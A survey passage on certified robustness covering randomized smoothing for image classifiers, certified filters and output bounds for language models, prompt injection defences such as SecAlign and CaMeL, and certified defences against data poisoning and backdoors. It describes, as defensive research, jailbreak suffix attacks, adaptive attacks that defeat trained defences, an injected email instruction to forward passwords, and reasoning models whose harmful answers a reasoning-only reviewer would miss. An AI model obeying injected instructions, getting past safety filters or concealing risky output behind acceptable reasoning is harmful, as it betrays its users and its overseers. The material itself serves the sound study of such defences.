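The proof allows any base model, but the radius is useful only if that model classifies noisy images correctly. An ordinary model usually doesn't, because it saw none in training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base model has trained only on clean images. The tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

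The simplest remedy is noise training, which adds noise with the same σ to the training images. Lecuyer and colleagues used it in PixelDP, the method that produced the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Cohen and colleagues trained the same way and proved a larger certified radius.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added an attack to training. For each training image, they used PGD to find a nearby image that lowered the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, then trained the model on noisy copies of the altered image. Standard adversarial training, which attacks the base model directly, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not optimise the model for the vote.

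A denoiser, a network that removes noise, makes it possible to use an existing classifier unchanged. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) trained a denoiser and placed it in front of the classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, trained no new models for their ImageNet results. They used a public diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Such a model handles many noise levels, so their method selects the level that matches σ and denoises the image in one pass. The usual gradual denoising gave lower accuracy, perhaps because each step adds a little new noise and destroys information about the original image.

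A denoiser also makes mistakes, and its output can differ from the images the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and retrain the classifier on the resulting images.

The table gives clean / certified accuracy on ImageNet as percentages. Each radius has its own clean figure because larger radii usually need more noise.

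| Method | Preparation for noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2019 | Noise training | 33 / 16 | not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Noise training | 67 / 49 | 44 / 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | Adversarial training under noise | 65 / 56 | 40 / 20 |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | Custom denoiser | 60 / 33 | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Public diffusion model | 82.8 / 71.1 | 60.0 / 13.1 |
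| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Diffusion model and retrained classifier | 79 / 74 | 68 / 29 |

The increase from 71.1 to 74 per cent is not reliable evidence of progress. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about nine points either way, and they used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues did. Their comparison using only the smaller classifier is more informative. At radius 0.5, that classifier reached 62 per cent without retraining, 68 per cent after retraining on ordinary denoised images and 74 per cent with their method.

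All these methods use one noise level for every image, although the best level varies from image to image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) train a second model to choose the noise level σ for each input. They also smooth this second model and certify that σ stays constant near the input, because an attacker might try to change it. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up. On ImageNet they report gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60 per cent more computation per prediction.

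### How much protection the radius gives

Cohen and colleagues calculate that, within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of a step per number. The attacker in the sloth example could change every number by two steps, which on a picture of this size is a distance of 3.04, just outside the largest radius in the table.

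Smoothing can be compared more fairly with certified training on small images. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.43, so a smoothing certificate with radius 0.5 covers all changes of up to 2/255 per value. Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5 per cent certified accuracy at that radius, with 91.2 per cent clean accuracy, after fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images. The best certified training result at 2/255 was 66.0 per cent certified and 83.5 per cent clean. Smoothing therefore gives almost the same certified accuracy with about half as many errors on clean images, but it uses a much larger classifier and extra training data, and its guarantee is statistical.

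Certified training does better than random sampling when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. Such changes can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, and Salman and colleagues' best networks certify 25 per cent of images at radius 1.75. Certified training reaches 35.5 per cent at 8/255.

As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out, even an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate.

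### What a smoothing certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card, using 100,000 noisy copies of it. Predicting a picture's class without certifying a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and 65 per cent of the predictions were correct.

Fewer copies also mean more abstentions, because the program answers only if the lead is statistically clear. Their classifier abstained on 12 per cent of pictures with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. The certificate rules out only a change in the true majority class, so an attacker may still be able to make the program abstain most of the time by altering the picture within the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie.

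Denoisers add to the computing time. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of an image for each ImageNet certificate, and report 1.5 seconds per image on a much faster graphics card, with 32 images in a batch. A certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each copy.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on large Lipschitz networks, argues that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical, and that lowering it requires many more samples. The first point has some merit, since 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. The second seems overstated. If all 100,000 noisy samples receive the same label at σ = 0.5, cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of samples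 restores it.

The bigger problem is the basic cost of thousands of runs per input. Some methods that *RRISE* (2026) surveys stop sampling once the radius is stable, or spend fewer samples on easy inputs. Others replace most of the runs with an approximation, which changes what the certificate means:

- Lin and colleagues run the model once, estimate how noise would spread through it by treating most of the network as locally linear, and draw samples from that estimate. This is almost ten times faster on standard hardware and up to 494 times faster on small devices. They give a theoretical argument for the certificate's validity, but the confidence interval describes the estimate and not the real votes, so the guarantee is only as good as the approximation.
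- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a proxy that needs sampling only once, when somebody calibrates it. The total falls from 2,000 runs per input to 51. The guarantee bounds the error on average across inputs, so it is not a sound certificate for each one.

### Estimating failure rates

To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs a distribution to draw inputs from and a way to recognise a failure. If 10,000 independent draws produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation is the same as for a unanimous vote with α = 0.05, and gives a lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9997. It applies to any model a tester can run, including a language model, provided that the draws represent the prompts of interest.

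The upper bound on the failure rate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of draws, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate such rates with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method needs a measure that rises as an input gets closer to failure, such as the highest score the model gives any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. An input counts as a failure when this difference is zero or more.

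The program draws 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10 per cent with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the cutoff. The program duplicates the kept inputs until it has 10,000 again, then moves each one in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the cutoff. It then keeps the top 10 per cent of the new set, and repeats the process until the cutoff reaches zero. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40 per cent of the inputs fail after six rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million.

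Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small collision-detection network with 500 properties whose truth was already known. It found a counterexample for each of the 172 false properties and none for the 328 true ones, typically in about three seconds per property. Simple sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the false ones. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking five to fifteen minutes per estimate.

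They also used it to track certified training on a classifier of handwritten digits. The training targeted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and it also made failures rarer at 0.2. At 0.3, failures became more common again after about 20 passes through the data.

A counterexample found by splitting proves that the model can fail, but an estimate of zero doesn't rule out failures, because the random steps may have missed them. Cohen and colleagues decided against using splitting for their certificates because it seemed to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

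*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many inputs make a network violate a given property. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true number, however rare the failures are. The paper's tool, NPAQ, translates the network and the property into a logical formula whose solutions are the failing inputs. It splits the solutions at random into buckets of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one bucket and multiplies by the number of buckets. If one of 1,024 buckets holds 30 solutions, the estimate is 30,720.

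Counting counterexamples is at least as hard as finding one, and NPAQ handles only binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. The largest network in the study had 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of 1,056 formulas within a limit of 24 hours each. Two forms of adversarial training, a training-time defence, left these networks less robust than ordinary training did.

### Random inputs and attackers

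A low failure rate doesn't protect a model from an attacker who searches for failures. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph lies 0.5 from a flat boundary, beyond which the model gives a wrong answer. A tester runs the model on 10,000 copies with noise of σ = 0.1. The noise moves each copy a distance of about 5.5, but almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. Each copy has about a three in ten million chance of crossing, so the tester will almost certainly see no failures and correctly report a rate below 0.03 per cent. An attacker who follows the gradient moves directly towards the boundary and needs a change less than a tenth as long as the typical random one.

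Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An attacker may be able to exploit failures even if they have probability zero under the chosen distribution. But if an exact or approximate count of failures is zero, Baluta and colleagues' guarantee means, with the stated confidence, that there are none for an attacker to find.

Randomized smoothing can use the same 10,000 runs to give a guarantee against an attacker. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 99.97 per cent of noisy copies get the right class, which gives a radius of 0.1 × 3.43 = 0.34 within which no change to the input can alter the majority vote. The attacker can choose any input within that radius, because the defender adds the noise afterwards and the attacker cannot control it. A failure-rate test gives no such protection, since it tests randomly drawn inputs and an attacker can pick others.

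The base model alone has no such protection. It may have an adversarial example only 0.01 from the photograph, inside a very small region of misclassified inputs. The vote still gives the right answer at that point, because nearly all the noisy copies around it fall outside the region.

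## What can be certified about the behaviour of a large language model?

Developers can certify that a filter will still catch a harmful request after an attacker adds a limited number of words to it. They can also bound how often a model breaks a rule that a program can check, on one prompt or across a stated collection of prompts. No existing method certifies that a large language model will never give a harmful answer.

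A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program samples one from these probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

### Why the image methods do not carry over

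Text is made of discrete tokens, so a small change to a text has to mean a change to a small number of tokens, whereas a small change to an image can be a slight change in a pixel's brightness. Changing a single token can reverse an instruction, for example by replacing "lock" with "unlock".

Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to jailbreak a model doesn't need to hide the attack from human readers, and that the added text can be longer than the request itself. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^94 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

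A language model's answers are also harder to handle because it can produce any text, and may produce different text each time, whereas an image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an extra program to sort the model's answers into classes, so that smoothing can treat the whole system as a classifier. But somebody still has to decide which answers count as harmful, and Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER*, a paper on a verifier for language models, that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Certificates therefore rely on a judge, such as a list of banned strings or a trained classifier, and cover only what that judge detects.

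Large language models are too big for most of the remaining methods. Llama 3.3, one of the models Wadhwa and colleagues tested, has 70 billion parameters, almost a million times as many as the image transformers in VNN-COMP's robustness benchmark.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoid most of these problems by certifying a filter in front of the model instead of the model itself. Suppose the filter flags "Write an email that tricks my neighbour into revealing her password", and an attacker adds nonsense tokens to the end until the filter lets the prompt through. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on a copy without the last token, a copy without the last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

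If the attacker added at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened copies is the original request. The filter flags that request, so erase-and-check must flag the attacked prompt. This holds for every suffix of up to *d* tokens, regardless of how the attacker found it or how the filter works.

The number of shortened copies depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a received prompt of 40 tokens.

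| Where the attacker adds tokens | Copies to check, *d* = 3 | Copies to check, *d* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 117 | 610 |
| Scattered anywhere | 10,700 | about 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues built two filters to detect harmful prompts. One uses Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The other is DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on harmful prompts, safe prompts and shortened copies of the safe ones. They tested both on AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. The Llama 2 filter caught 92 per cent of the full set, and DistilBERT caught all 120 requests that they had kept out of its training and tuning.

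These are also the certified detection rates, because erase-and-check always detects a request that the filter catches in its original form. Without the erasures, an attack that added only 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30 per cent of the copies restored the rate to over 90 per cent against the same attack, but a partial check gives no certificate.

Every extra copy gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, independently, erase-and-check would flag 2 per cent of safe prompts with 21 checks and 46 per cent with 611. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97 per cent of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98 per cent. The DistilBERT version did equally well at this when checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, probably because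 its training included shortened safe prompts. Those checks took 0.3 seconds per prompt, whereas protecting against only six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

Erase-and-check guarantees nothing about a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form. The threat model also covers only added tokens, so the guarantee for a request does not extend to a reworded or translated version, which the filter must detect on its own. DistilBERT's perfect score came from requests in the same collection as its training examples. With 95 per cent confidence, it misses less than 2.5 per cent of such requests, but it could miss a much larger share of other kinds.

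### Smoothing for text

Smoothing can cover replaced tokens as well as added ones. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for its success rate. If each copy has an 80 per cent chance of failing to jailbreak the model, the probability that at least half of ten copies fail is 99.4 per cent.

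The formula assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that enough changes make an attack fail with at least a stated probability. The guarantee still covers only attacks that are as fragile as the assumption requires, and an attacker can look for one that withstands more changes.

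In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) make no assumption about the attack. They smooth a detector of harmful prompts by running it on randomly altered copies of each prompt. In one version, the noise hides each token with probability 0.1. If an attacker replaces *d* tokens, the noise hides all of them in a share 0.1^*d* of the copies, which then look just like copies of the original prompt. In the worst case, the detector misses all the remaining copies. A detector that flagged every copy of the original is therefore guaranteed to flag only 10 per cent of the copies after one replacement, 1 per cent after two and 0.01 per cent after four.

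Chen and colleagues raise the alarm when the detector flags more than about 46 copies in a million, because a majority vote would certify nothing here. With this threshold, they can certify at most four replacements. They used a million noisy copies of each prompt to compute its certificate. Even detecting such a low rate on an incoming prompt would take tens of thousands of runs. They chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but did not independently estimate how often it would cause false alarms in use.

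A detector based on GPT-4o reached an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 AdvBench requests when tokens were randomly replaced instead of masked. In the same study, a manual estimate of how many tokens could change before each request might stop being harmful averaged 2.12. The certified radius is therefore close to the largest that makes sense for these requests, but it is only about two tokens, and the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

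For suffix attacks, one certification method appends padding to each request and certifies replacements within the smoothed region, which includes the padding. A Llama-3-8B detector reached an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens with this method. The certificate applies to the padded prompt, so this figure doesn't mean that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that makes copies of a prompt, each keeping a random selection of its tokens. If each copy keeps 10 of 20 tokens, any three altered tokens will all be missing from about 10.5 per cent of the copies. Keeping fewer tokens removes the attack more often but makes the prompt harder to classify. Alignment training on noisy text is meant to prepare the base model for these incomplete prompts, as training on noisy images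 does for image classifiers.

### Bounds on a model's answers

A certified filter gives no information about what the model would write if a prompt got through. For a single prompt, BEAVER can bound the probability that the answer obeys a given rule. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished text. When an answer is complete, the judge checks whether it obeys the rule.

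Suppose the answers found so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.65, those that break it have 0.15, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to text not yet explored. Then the model obeys the rule with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. These bounds are certain, and further search can only tighten them.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model breaks the rule more than 10 per cent of the time, and safe otherwise. The example is already certified as risky, since even the upper bound on the probability that the model follows the rule is below 0.9. "Safe" is a weak label, because a safe prompt can still produce a violation one time in ten.

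In one test of BEAVER, models had to continue texts under instructions designed to provoke toxic language. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 prompts as risky and one as safe. A verifier that sampled complete answers with the same budget certified only 34 as risky. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe. Each prompt took about two minutes, but the answers were at most 32 tokens long. The tree grows quickly with answer length, and the method needs token probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

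Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning contained acceptable draft code, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers only. They shift the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful responses, then add up the original model's probabilities for the harmful answers they find. The sum is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, even if the direction was badly chosen. The method can prove that harmful answers are possible when ordinary sampling finds none, but not that a prompt is safe.

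### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois, which also developed BEAVER, has used random sampling to certify bias and knowledge over stated distributions of prompts. The bias test, described in *Lumos* (2025), takes two prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute of a person, such as gender or race, and adds the same randomly chosen, bias-provoking text to both. A judge decides whether the two responses differ in a biased way. If 45 of 50 random draws pass, the true pass rate lies between 78 and 97 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

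Knowledge certificates work similarly, using questions drawn from a network of linked facts. They bound how often the model answers questions from that network correctly. Neither certificate covers prompts outside its distribution.

BEAVER can be combined with this kind of sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts that tried to extract email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. If BEAVER certifies 144 of the 300 as risky, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 42 per cent of prompts in the distribution are risky. All five models had a lower bound of at least 42 per cent. This test measures leakage under chosen prompts; it does not provide the limit on leakage that private pretraining aims for. It would also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the sampled prompts.

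Some methods reduce errors by withholding uncertain answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) used labelled examples to decide which answers to release while keeping the error rate below a target. Of 51 certificates obtained with one standard bound, 47 were for JSON, a structured data format. Question answering, text classification and labelling names in text received almost none at error targets of 10 per cent or less. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of generated text and enforces a safety constraint by changing how the model selects tokens.

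### Forecasting rare behaviours

A test of 1,000 prompts may miss a failure that appears when the model answers a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. A model that refuses a prompt a thousand times in a row may still have a small chance of complying with it.

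The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. If *p* is the highest probability expected among *n* prompts, the method assumes that −log₁₀ *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *p* is 10⁻⁸ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000, −log₁₀ *p* falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 10^(−4.5), or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 prompts and about one in 2,400 for 100,000.

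Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

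These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are not certificates, because they depend on a trend continuing beyond the data and on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the data. An attacker who learns from failed attempts violates the second condition.

### Compact proofs from interpretability

A proof can sometimes cover every possible input if researchers understand how the model works. Mechanistic interpretability uses a network's parameters and internal calculations to work out what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how models work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

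The main experiments used 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the models, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

The networks work by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can check sequences with at most three different numbers and use worst-case bounds to cover the rest. This takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

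Proofs that used more of the explanation needed only about 2^21 operations, but the best of them proved a bound of only 70.2 per cent. The explanation leaves out small, irregular parts of the calculation, and a proof must assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. Even when the actual errors are tiny, these assumptions can add up across components until the bound is useless. This is a serious obstacle for a model like Llama 3.3, which has about eight million times as many parameters and many layers. For now, compact proofs are also useful for judging explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

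### Training defences without certificates

Most developers who want a model to resist attacks train it on examples of them. A common attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model reads for its user. SecAlign, a defence introduced in 2024, uses preference training. Each example contains an injected instruction, a good response that carries out the user's task and a bad response that obeys the attacker.

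Training raises the ratio of the good response's probability to the bad one's. If *r* is the change in the logarithm of this ratio since training began, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−*cr*)), where *c* is a constant. With *c* = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.13 when *r* reaches 20. The loss measures success on the training examples and does not bound the model's behaviour on other injections. Later versions, including Meta's SecAlign models from 2025, extended the approach to larger models but did not add a certificate.

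These defences did well against the attacks in their original evaluations and much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with jailbreaks when they tested PAT, a defence based on adversarial training, on Llama-3-8B. The refusal rate stayed between 96 and 100 per cent when attackers prepared their prompts without access to the defence, but fell to zero when the attack targeted the complete defended system.

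Randomised defences still produced refusals in 64 to 82 per cent of cases on the same model. Chen and colleagues think these figures are too optimistic, because the randomness may only have made successful attacks harder to find. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives impossibility results for defences that wrap a model to stop prompt injections, but presents them as a reason to design better defences rather than give up.

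### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025 by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, limits the harm an injection can do even if it deceives the model. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email. One language model receives only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the notes. Another model extracts the address from the email, but it has no access to tools and cannot change the program.

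An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks these records against a security policy. If Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the instruction cannot add that step to the program, but it could still make the model extract the wrong address. The policy can then block the message or require the user's approval, because the address came from an untrusted source.

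The guarantee therefore depends on the interpreter and the policies, and holds even if the model that reads the email is completely fooled. Somebody has to write suitable policies, and the system is less convenient for tasks where the next step depends on what a document contains. The guarantee also doesn't make the model's text reliable, so an injected email could still cause a false summary without triggering any forbidden action.

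### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue for applying this kind of assurance to much more powerful systems. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that controls a power grid, the proof might show that the chance of overloading a line stays below a stated limit.

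Supporters argue that testing cannot cover everything a highly capable AI might do. They also point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI could search for the proof and a small, trusted program could check it. The proof could apply to a plan or controller that the AI produces, so no one would have to understand the AI's own parameters.

Critics, including Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), object that a proof applies to a mathematical model, not directly to the physical world. Nobody has a complete model of human society or biology, and small errors in measuring the starting conditions can make predictions wrong. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that operators can monitor a system and switch to a safer one when the surroundings stop matching the model.

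Wadhwa and colleagues obtained sound bounds for a 70-billion-parameter model, a scale at which many researchers had considered this infeasible. But they had to choose a judge for each rule, limit answers to a few dozen tokens and treat a violation rate of up to 10 per cent as safe. CaMeL gets further by proving narrower properties, such as "never send this file to an outsider", which software can enforce. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for "never cause harm".

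## Can a training procedure be shown to withstand poisoned data?

A training procedure can be shown to withstand a limited number of poisoned records, one prediction at a time. The proof guarantees that changing up to *k* training records cannot alter the trained model's answer for a given input. Researchers have proved this for classifiers of handwritten digits with *k* at several hundred, but the same method reaches only nine for classifiers of small colour photographs.

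In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues proposed an earlier certified defence that bounded a classifier's average error after poisoning. A classifier with a low average error can still misdiagnose a patient whom an attacker targets, so most later methods certify individual predictions.

Showing that a training procedure withstands poisoned data is harder than certifying a trained model's robustness to altered inputs, because poisoning can change every weight. A poisoned record affects the gradient in the first round that uses it and shifts the weights slightly, which changes the gradients of the clean records in every later round. If a clinic has 10,000 training records, an attacker has about 10^33 ways to choose ten of them and can alter each choice in countless ways. Each altered dataset may produce a different model, and there are too many for the clinic to test.

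### Partition voting

One solution is to limit how much of the system a record can influence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many models on separate data:

1. Assign each training record to one of, say, 50 parts, using a rule that depends only on the record itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder.
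2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all 50 models on the new input and return the most common answer.

The rule that assigns records to parts must ignore a record's position in the list. Otherwise, one record inserted at the top could move all the others into different parts and change all 50 models. Training must also be repeatable, so the program sorts the records in each part and fixes the random seed.

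Suppose 31 models vote for class A, 12 for B and 7 for other classes. Inserting or deleting a record changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Even fifty poisoned records in the same part change at most one vote. The attacker does the most damage by turning a vote for A into a vote for B, which cuts A's lead of 19 by two. After nine such changes A still leads by 22 to 21, but a tenth would put B ahead. A therefore still wins after any nine insertions or deletions, even if the attacker knows the rule and chooses which parts to poison.

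Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different part. The certificate in this example therefore covers four altered records.

The clinic can use this method without a clean copy of its data. If its data differ from the clean set by at most nine insertions or deletions, the clean set would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

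The table shows how many changes Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Label changes only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The second column assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. The rule that assigns images to parts ignores the labels, so changing a label affects only one part.

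A large certificate requires many models, each trained on little data. To withstand 500 insertions, the winning class needs a lead of about 1,000 votes, so there must be at least 1,000 models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which leaves at most 60 per model. A model can learn a fair amount about digits from that many images, but much less about the varied photographs in CIFAR-10. Accuracy is lower even on MNIST, where the label-only version kept just over 93 per cent, while ordinary classifiers exceed 99 per cent.

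Using more models also takes more computation and memory. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that a label-only certificate for MNIST with 3,000 models took about 20 hours to produce. It took 3,000 times as much memory as a single model, and each prediction requires running all 3,000 models.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) get larger certificates by training several models on each record. They split the data into smaller parts and train each model on a combination of them. A poisoned record can then change several votes out of a larger total, but some of those votes were already against the winning class, so the attacker gains less from changing them.

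There may be little room to improve the voting itself. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require at least *n* clean records, a training set of *N* records can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as they use the most data-efficient learner. Larger certificates would then depend mainly on models that learn from fewer examples.

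### Bounds on every weight

Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training certifies a single model. Like interval bound propagation, it uses intervals for inputs, but it also tracks a range for every weight through every training update.

Each weight starts with one known value. In each round, the program computes a range for every record's gradient and combines these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for up to *n* poisoned records. It then uses this to update each weight's range. After training, it runs a test input through the network with these ranges. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed poisoning can change the prediction.

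If the attacker can replace records with anything, a single record could have an enormous gradient. Training must therefore clip every gradient, cutting it off at a fixed limit in each direction.

A model with one weight, *w*, shows how the bounds work and why they become loose. The weight starts at 0, and each clean record has the gradient *w* − 0.5, which pulls the weight towards 0.5. Every round uses the same ten records, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients clipped to between −1 and 1. The attacker may replace one record.

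In the first round, the nine clean gradients add up to −4.5 and the poisoned one adds between −1 and 1. The average is between −0.55 and −0.35, so the new weight is between 0.035 and 0.055. From then on the clean gradients have ranges too, because they depend on the weight. The interval calculation combines the highest possible weight with a gradient that occurs only at the lowest possible weight. After 20 rounds, it gives a range of −0.09 to 0.94 for the weight, although the attacker can only move the weight to a value between 0.33 and 0.52.

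Real networks have the same problem in many more dimensions. The method also assumes that the attacker can poison *n* records in every batch and can choose a different worst set of records for each weight. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches, which reduce the influence of the poisoned records, or fewer passes through the data. The guarantees are weaker for larger networks. They are also weaker for classifiers with more than two classes, because intervals bound the usual loss function poorly.

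The results depend heavily on the task and the threat model:

- **Household electricity use.** A network with 50 hidden units still had a meaningful bound on its error when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records.
- **Handwritten digits.** With each image reduced to 32 numbers, certifying MNIST against label changes took a few seconds. Partition voting gave stronger certificates in every comparison.
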